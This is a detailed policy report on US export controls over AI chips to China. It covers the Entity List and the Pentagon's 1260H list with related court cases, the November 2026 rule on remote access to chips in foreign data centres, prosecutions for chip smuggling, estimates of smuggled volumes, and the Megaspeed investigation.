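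The committee's vote therefore rested on allegations that, as far as the public can judge, varied widely in strength. Reuters' sources said that the administration wanted to avoid a new quarrel with Beijing, so BIS does not seem to have held back for lack of evidence. According to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the Reuters report, one source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid such a quarrel by keeping Chinese companies off the list. The same article quotes Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS replied only that it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times,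 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman urged Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology.

BIS does not appear to have listed DeepSeek since then, and the Pentagon left it off the June 2026 edition of the 1260H list. An exporter could therefore still seek case-by-case review of an H200 sale to DeepSeek, but not of a sale to Zhipu.

### Why governments barred DeepSeek from official devices

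Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, for reasons unrelated to chips and mostly unrelated to the Chinese military.

On 31 January 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, citing cross-border data transfers and the risk of leaks. Australia ordered the removal of DeepSeek products from government systems on 4 February. Its Home Affairs department pointed to the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. The Czech government barred DeepSeek from public administration in July over a similar concern that Chinese law can oblige the company to cooperate with the state.

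South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025 as a precaution, and the privacy regulator then examined the app. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. One recipient was an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had already admitted that it had not taken full account of Korean privacy law.

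Italy's privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from handling any Italian user's data, not just data from official devices, because the company had not properly explained what it did with the data. DeepSeek had replied that European law did not apply to it.

These decisions required much less proof than an Entity List case should. A government can choose its own software, other chatbots are easy to find, and the mere possibility that Beijing could read an official's prompts is a fair reason to avoid one. But this argument applies only to DeepSeek's app and website, which send prompts to the company's servers. An agency that downloads the published weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to China.

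In the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress told the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company off military systems. Congress named both companies in the text instead of relying on either blacklist.

### The Pentagon's list and its test

The 1260H list is named after a section of the defence law for fiscal 2021. The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which companies go on it, without an interagency vote. The Pentagon must update the list at least once a year until the end of 2030.

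The Pentagon can put a company on its 1260H list if the company operates directly or indirectly in the United States, does commercial business, and has one of two kinds of link to the Chinese state. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the first is ownership, control or affiliation involving the military, the security services or certain other government bodies. The second is being a "military-civil fusion" contributor to China's defence industry, meaning a civilian company that helps build up the country's military capacity. The Pentagon does not have to show that the company sold anything to China's armed forces.

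Alibaba and Baidu have been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since 8 June 2026. The Pentagon had published a very similar version in February but withdrew it (DLA Piper, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the same two reasons for both companies. Each is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's holdings in state companies. Each also counts as a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates China's internet industry. The published reasons do not mention chips, AI models or any military contract. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that both companies reject the label.

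SenseTime is on the list for the same two reasons as Alibaba and Baidu, with no reference to Xinjiang. Inspur is listed for its ties to the industry ministry, SASAC and the agency that oversees China's defence industry. Zhipu is absent, even though BIS had cited military modernisation when it put the company on the Entity List.

The Pentagon also treats Chinese state awards as evidence against a company. China gives the title "Little Giant" to promising specialised firms and "Single Champion" to leading manufacturers in a niche. In the June notice, the Pentagon based its case against the solar-panel maker JA Solar entirely on these two titles. It regards them as help that the company knowingly accepted under China's military-industrial plans.

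A listing used to be mainly an embarrassment. Congress has since attached consequences to it, which WilmerHale sets out:

- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control.
- From 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products, although components inside a larger product are exempt.
- It may not contract with a company that also does business with a lobbying firm working for a listed company.

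Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) suggests that the first ban may change little for now, given which companies are on the list. Alibaba, for example, was never likely to be a major Pentagon supplier. The lobbying ban had a faster effect, because Washington lobbying firms had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors.

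Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a listing also makes the Treasury more likely to add a company to a separate list, which bars Americans from trading in the company's shares. That would hurt Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in New York, far more than losing any Pentagon contract.

A listed company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider by emailing its arguments and evidence. It can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies on the Entity List cannot do.

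### How courts have tested the military label

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case, in March 2021. The Pentagon had listed it two months earlier under an older law, Section 1237 of the defence act for fiscal 1999, and a listing at that time barred Americans from investing in the company. The evidence included an award Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese government and the company's spending on 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence far too weak. He read "affiliated" in the law to mean effective control or common ownership, neither of which the Pentagon had shown, and he blocked the designation. The Pentagon agreed in May to drop it.

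By then Congress had written the broader 1260H test, and early court challenges under it were less successful. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued in 2024. The Pentagon removed it from the list, then immediately relisted it with a new explanation. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the second listing, holding that the Pentagon had substantial evidence and that courts owe defence officials some deference on national security.

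In September 2025 Judge Friedman rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting the drone maker DJI, but found that one valid ground was enough. The Chinese government had recognised DJI as a national technology centre, which brings benefits, and its drones have substantial military as well as civilian uses. DJI pointed out that its policies forbid military use, but Friedman held that this made no difference, because the drones' usefulness to an army does not depend on what the maker wants. The same reasoning would easily apply to AI companies, as many have some form of state recognition and general-purpose models have obvious military uses.

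In June 2026 WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had successfully defended its 1260H powers. Two months later a judge blocked the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. CNA's *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* (2026) reports that WuXi had called its designation arbitrary and "the product of political pressure". The Pentagon had said that SASAC indirectly owned the company. Chief Judge James Boasberg found that officials had mistaken the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

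The share of a fund's money invested in a company can differ greatly from the share of the company the fund owns. If a $1 billion fund puts 5 per cent of its money into a company worth $40 billion, it invests $50 million, which buys about 0.125 per cent of the company.

The Pentagon removed WuXi from its list in November 2026, three months after the order, but the removal may not last. Boasberg's injunction was preliminary, and he left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026). The removal notice was "without prejudice to relisting" (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). Hesai's experience shows how quickly a company can be relisted.

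Alibaba's case is still open. It sued in San Jose in June 2026, arguing that its designation had "no basis in fact or law" and was driving away American backers, according to Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*. On 26 October it won a preliminary injunction against the lobbying ban only. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported that the government may no longer refuse Pentagon contracts to companies because of their dealings with Alibaba's lobbyists. *阿里巴巴胜诉* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网 based on Bloomberg's coverage, notes that the judge did not rule on the listing itself.

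Boasberg's ruling only partly helps Alibaba. WuXi could disprove a specific claim about who owned its shares, but the Pentagon accuses Alibaba of affiliation, which is harder to measure. Much will therefore depend on whether the court reads "affiliation" as narrowly as Contreras did for Xiaomi.

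## Renting chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use thousands of Nvidia chips without owning them by paying a data-centre operator in another country to install them, sending its data and instructions over the internet, and downloading the results. By 2026 such renting was a large business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of a block of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan owned by a local company, Datasection.

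### Why renting was not an export

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 10,000 H200s and rents all of them to Alibaba. The buyer is Malaysian, so the sale passes the headquarters test. Alibaba never possesses a chip, so nobody has exported or transferred one to it. Only the weights of Alibaba's own model reach China, and no US rule in force controls them.

BIS itself had taken the view that renting was outside its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It treated software in much the same way, so a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download the code. The 2009 opinion predated the large-scale renting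 of AI chips, but it still stood when BIS began to control those chips.

BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial tenants, and a seller could rarely know in advance what a general-purpose model would be used for.

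Many members of Congress thought BIS needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access itself. In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues) predicted that this bill or something like it would move forward. BIS acted a week later without waiting for the bill.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

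The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It still applies to the movement of chips, and whether a chip needs a licence now depends on who will use it remotely after it arrives. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but BIS chose a less direct method.

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including Japan and France. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its 2009 position but not abandoned it.

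In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, a server maker would find it hard to plead ignorance if it shipped 5,000 chips to a new company in Johor with a Chinese-language website, a loan that depended on one unnamed tenant, and no other customers.

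A foreign-made product can normally be exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS does not allow this exemption for products containing advanced AI chips, so the rules apply even when a foreign manufacturer has built the chip into a much larger machine.

**How much computing power the limit allows.** An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a tenant can use up to 757 of them without putting the data centre over the limit of 12,000,000. Nvidia now sells most of its best chips in racks of 72 that work as one machine, and these reach the limit much sooner. The figures below use Nvidia's published dense speeds.

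| Equipment | TPP per chip | TPP per rack of 72 | Chips within the limit | Full racks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | Not sold in this form | 757 | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 40,000 | 2,880,000 | 300 | 4 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 60,000 | 4,320,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 140,000 | 10,080,000 | 85 | 1 |

The last row could be too generous, because Nvidia advertises a higher speed for the Rubin chip when running a finished model than when training one. If BIS counted the higher speed, a single rack would come to 14,400,000 and would need a licence.

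The limit is far too low for a frontier training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years on 757 H200s. But a tenant with that many chips could match the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 in about 3,700 hours, or five months. BIS's limit therefore still allows a company to train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024, and better algorithms will allow it to do more with the same chips each year.

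TPP measures speed, so a TPP limit restricts how much computing power a tenant can use at once, not how much computation it does in total. Renting 700 H200s for three years provides about eleven times as much computation as renting 10,000 for a week, but only the shorter rental exceeds the limit.

BIS adds up the chips at a single data centre or across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H200s in Johor and another 500 in Singapore, each site has a total processing performance of 7.9 million and needs no licence. If the operator connects the two sites so that they can work on the same job, their combined total is 15.8 million and they need a licence.

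The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese tenants in one building. In explaining it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H200s each would be well within the limit if it applies to each tenant, but over it if it applies to all of them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would be sensible under either reading. It also suggests that companies raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

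A change of end use counts as a transfer, so the rule can also apply when a tenant grows. If a Chinese tenant goes from renting 600 H200s to 800, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must obtain a licence.

**Recommendation systems.** BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a customer, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exemption matters a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest such systems. But chips used to rank videos can also train a language model, and a data centre operator that respects its tenant's privacy may not be able to tell which the tenant is doing.

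### Existing tenants and the argument over old deals

Some operators were already over the limit when BIS published the rule. To keep serving those tenants, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Under the rule's wording, applying by that date is not enough. An operator that allows 30 days for a decision would need to apply by mid-January, while BIS is still collecting public comments on the rule. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can qualify for a shorter grace period, which AIAIAI.FYI says ends on 21 December.

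Operators that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat over a fine because the legal basis for a fine is uncertain. An operator that keeps the same chips and the same tenant has not exported anything or changed the end use. But it will want newer chips within a few years, and BIS can block their export.

BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legal status of deployments that predate the rule. Whether these claims are correct matters because an operator or server maker that broke the old rules could face heavy fines.

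BIS could base its case on the headquarters test. It describes the existing requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China, so it could argue that servers built to one Chinese tenant's order were exported for that tenant, whoever owned them. This argument is at least plausible for a company set up to serve a single customer, but much weaker for a general cloud provider that later found Chinese customers.

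The operators have the stronger case in the wider argument. They can cite two published opinions that providing computing capacity was not covered, and BIS itself described the November rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the activity was not already illegal. Parekh makes the same point in political terms, arguing that most of what the Journal described was a system that the US government had chosen.

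### Five countries and an American exception

The second half of the rule requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who rents them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the parties meet certain reporting requirements. If Microsoft, a Malaysian company and a Japanese company each owned a data centre in Johor, Microsoft could receive H200s without a licence by meeting those requirements, while the other two would have to apply for one, even if they had no Chinese customers and had never broken a rule.

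The exclusion treats nationality as a sign of trustworthiness. This makes some sense, because an American parent company has staff, records and assets within reach of a US court, so officials can question it without asking another government's permission. But nationality is weak evidence of how carefully a company checks its customers. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can install chips while local competitors wait for licences.

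American companies are still subject to the limit on remote access. If Microsoft wanted new chips in Johor so that it could rent 2,000 H200s to ByteDance, it would need a licence, just as a Malaysian operator would.

The rule also affects the five governments directly. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List. Malaysia had already moved closer to American policy in July 2025, when it began to require a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. That permit applies to chips leaving Malaysia, not to Chinese companies renting chips inside the country. Such rentals break no Malaysian law and bring in investment that the government has worked hard to attract.

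### The first three weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS had publicly decided any cases. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported on 26 November that server makers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) attributes the instruction to Nvidia, citing the Financial Times. Neither report mentions Brazil, perhaps because it has far fewer such data centres.

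*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Selling may be difficult. A sale to another Malaysian company now needs a licence too, because it is a transfer within Malaysia. The only buyers who can avoid this requirement are American, which gives them good reason to offer a low price.

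SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which gives no list of deals or method. The figure is so exact that SemiAnalysis probably added up individual contracts. It is best read as the amount of business exposed to the rule rather than the amount lost, because delayed contracts may go ahead as soon as BIS grants a licence. Nobody can know how much of the total is delayed and how much is cancelled until the February deadline has passed.

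Part of the disruption comes from confusion. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. The confusion may be worse because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to answer such questions, did not draft the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

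### What a Chinese company can still rent

A Chinese company that wants to rent chips still has several lawful options, including renting them in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The new licence requirement does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, because they are never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore face more obstacles to renting Nvidia chips in Johor than in Virginia. US officials can at least subpoena a data centre operator in Virginia, and could cut off its customer under other laws, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with BIS's aim of keeping this computing power away from Chinese developers.

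The company could also rent from several unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each. If it joined several sites to train one large model, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, because each answer can come from a different building. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them overseas, which fits the way the limit works.

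A company could also take the more drastic step of moving its headquarters. The remote-access limit does not cover a company whose ultimate parent is genuinely based in Singapore, even if its founders and most of its engineers are Chinese. BIS has told sellers and data centres to look for Chinese ownership or control as well, so such a company should expect questions, and a nominal headquarters in Singapore would not be enough.

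Finally, the company or the data centre it rents from can apply to BIS for permission. BIS reviews these applications case by case and has not said how many it expects to approve.

### What BIS would have to see

To detect a breach, BIS would need information that is not visible from outside a data centre: who ultimately controls each tenant, how many chips the tenant can use at once, which other sites the data centre is linked to, and, if the tenant claims the exemption for recommendation systems, what it is actually running.

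The operator has most of this information in its contracts, billing records and network logs, but it can still be misled about the tenant. If it rents to a reseller in Singapore, which rents to a second company that serves a laboratory in Beijing, the operator's contract names only the reseller. The rule covers indirect access, but enforcing it still requires someone to trace the chain of customers.

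BIS can demand this information as a condition of a licence, so it will learn most about operators that apply. In the five listed countries, those should include the operators of nearly every new data centre without an American parent. Elsewhere it will learn much less, because a Japanese operator that buys Blackwells for its own customers, for example, needs no licence unless someone involved in the sale knows that a large Chinese tenant will use them, and a dishonest seller will not disclose that. The Tencent arrangement involved 15,000 Blackwells, a tenth of which would still be several times over the limit, and it became public through journalists.

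For those countries, BIS would need something closer to the reports banks make on suspicious customers. Operators would regularly report their largest tenants and those tenants' parent companies, and BIS would have the right to check the reports against billing records and visit the data centres. Foreign governments would have to agree to the visits. Until then, lenders may be more effective inspectors, because a bank can ask who will pay the rent before it finances a data centre and refuse the loan if it objects to them.

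## Chip smuggling and suspicion of the sellers

Smugglers physically move chips to China, whereas rented chips stay in the country where the operator installed them. Smugglers usually buy the chips in sales that look ordinary, so US investigators want to know what the sellers knew. In November 2026, their inquiries extended to Nvidia's chief executive.

### How a chip gets to China

Court papers in the American cases describe much the same route. A buyer outside China, which may be a working company or one that exists mainly on paper, places the order. In November 2025, for example, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa firm that had never handled a property deal. The buyer tells the supplier that the chips are for its own use or for a customer in a permitted country. An intermediary, often a freight or trading company, takes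 delivery, replaces the paperwork and sometimes the labels, and ships the chips on. The Chinese customer pays through other companies, so the supplier sees only the buyer's name.

The chips may change hands again inside China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. In most of the cases Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need.

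Smugglers have to lie to suppliers about the end user and to customs about the goods. This helps prosecutors, because a false document is easier to prove than the use of a chip in a Chinese data centre. It also helps in countries that do not enforce American export rules, such as Singapore, where deceiving a supplier can still be fraud. Grunewald notes that the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty there to running a smuggling operation.

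### Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro servers

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Houston announced the results of an investigation they called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

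Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. They alleged that Gong and others bought chips through stand-in buyers, and that workers in American warehouses covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan. The shipping papers described the goods as adapters and similar parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and discussed what story to tell the officials who had detained a shipment.

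On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Hsu's exports remained unlawful because the new policy still required a licence, which Hsu did not have.

The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a sales manager in Taiwan, an outside broker and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, with conspiring to violate the export-control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion in servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and used thousands of dummy machines to satisfy inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

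Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, names the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and notes that its story could be checked against the electricity its servers would need. A server with eight Blackwell chips costs about $400,000 and draws up to 14 kilowatts. The $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 of them, which would need nearly 90 megawatts, or more than 100 with cooling. All the data centres in Thailand have only a few hundred megawatts, so anyone who asked OBON where it would run the servers should have been sceptical of the answer.

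### What a seller has to know

A company that ships a chip without a required licence can face a civil fine even for an honest mistake. But before November 2026 a sale to a genuine Malaysian company usually needed no licence. If the buyer then secretly sent the chips to China, the buyer made the unlawful reexport, and the seller broke the rules only if it went ahead knowing that a violation had happened or was about to happen.

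"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the rental cases, so deliberate ignorance is no defence. To convict a seller, prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, which generally means the seller knew its conduct was unlawful.

A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The university had bought under another name, though some Cadence employees in China knew who the customer was.

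BIS's standing guidance lets a seller accept what a customer says about itself unless there is a "red flag", a warning sign that the seller must look into and resolve before shipping. For example, the customer may be reluctant to state the end use or may give a freight company as the final address. In May 2025 BIS added warning signs for AI chips, including a customer that bought no such chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling. It advised sellers to check when the customer was founded, who owns it and where its parent company is headquartered, and to obtain a signed statement of the end use.

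This system gives sellers a reason not to check their customers closely, because they may find a warning sign that obliges them to investigate or give up the sale. If they check less closely, they can keep selling, and BIS has to show that they deliberately avoided finding out more. Nvidia also sells many of its chips through server makers, so it can say that the server maker knew the customer best, while the server maker can point to Nvidia's approval of the customer as a partner.

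### How many chips get through

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and his co-authors drew on reports of individual smuggling operations and allowed for others that had gone unreported. The range is wide because the allowance for unreported smuggling is largely a matter of judgement.

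Customs records are another starting point for estimating smuggling, because a server sent from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' statistics. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

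Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used a similar mismatch in December 2026. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server made in Taiwan and moved to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Ordinary servers account for some of this, so SemiAnalysis also looked at prices. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

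SemiAnalysis also gives a much larger total, based partly on private sources. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It compares factory shipments with the data centres and installed chips reported outside China, and finds that many more chips were shipped than those reports account for.

These estimates are in chips, dollars and gigawatts, so the last column below converts them roughly into chips. The conversion assumes eight chips per server, a server price of $300,000 for the 2024–25 figure and $400,000 for 2026, and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's other power use.

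| Estimate | Period | Published figure | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | Median of 140,000 chips | 140,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Gap of $3.2 billion, Malaysia only | 85,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics | 2026 | At least about $11 billion | 220,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, all sources | Total by late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 830,000 to 1.15 million |

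Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the last figure into "up to 1.5 million" chips. This assumes one kilowatt per chip, which is too low for either recent generation when the power used by the rest of the server is included.

Public trade figures support only part of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.8 kilowatts each, 220,000 chips would use about 0.4 gigawatts. Adding 140,000 chips for each of 2024 and 2025 brings the total to half a million chips, or about 0.9 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow goes through the United States, where the Gatekeeper chips were relabelled, and that flow would be harder to see in Asian customs data.

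Lawful trade may also explain some of the 2026 gap. Licensed H200s are made in Taiwan but must pass through an American laboratory before they go to China. If they travelled inside servers, Taiwan would record them as exports to the United States, while China would record them as Taiwanese goods. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in one quarter of 2026, so the effect on the gap could be significant. It would not explain the high prices of servers in the Malaysian trade, which are better evidence of smuggling than the gap.

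Smuggling of at least 100,000 chips a year seems likely. The estimate of a million in total depends on data that outsiders cannot check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but much of the remote access was legal, so this figure does not measure smuggling alone.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, belonged to the Chinese games company 7Road until 2023. Its total assets then grew about ninetyfold in a year to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rose from nothing to more than $294 million in 2024, according to corporate records cited in Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Between 2023 and November 2025, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion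 or more. According to Grunewald, it placed many of them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

Renting was generally legal at the time if Megaspeed was not Chinese under the headquarters test. Grunewald cites reports that Megaspeed borrowed money from Alibaba, with its Malaysian business as collateral, and that most of its directors were based in China. Neither fact is enough to make it Chinese under that test. If officials found that Megaspeed was Chinese, the sales to it would have needed licences even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

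The most reliable account of the inquiry is a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments released on 16 November 2026. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

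In Singapore's own inquiry, police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

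Singapore complained that Washington had done little to help. It asked the Justice Department and the FBI for assistance in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. The joint statement mentions the shared inspection in June but does not address this complaint, and the Justice Department says it does not comment on continuing investigations. The help mattered because the Singapore police were trying to establish whether someone had lied about server purchases, and many of the relevant records were probably in American hands. The two governments have since agreed to keep talking about the case.

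The inquiry drew little public attention until late 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies suspected Alice Huang of working for Beijing and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a close relationship with her. (They are not related.) He acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November. A week later BIS published its rule on remote access.

Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia lasted eleven days. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, notes that days before his return the chair had said the board "does not intend" to bring him back. Trump then intervened on Huang's behalf. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and, on that basis, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether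 he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort.

The Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed as of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Hanson reported in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (2026) that by 3 December the department had blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of which had Megaspeed in their names.

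Public Trust Tracker had found no public charges or court filings in the Megaspeed inquiry by 1 December. The Justice Department says that under Trump it has charged 17 people with chip smuggling. Those charges came from six other investigations.

### What officials suspect and how the companies answer

**Diversion to China.** US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The most specific evidence comes from an audit Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and found "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one".

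If Nvidia is right, the missing chips had not been smuggled. But 50,000 chips are worth about $1.7 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid, and a rental company earns nothing from chips in a warehouse. The charges in the Super Micro case also show why an inspector would need to match serial numbers and switch the machines on, not just count boxes. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses.

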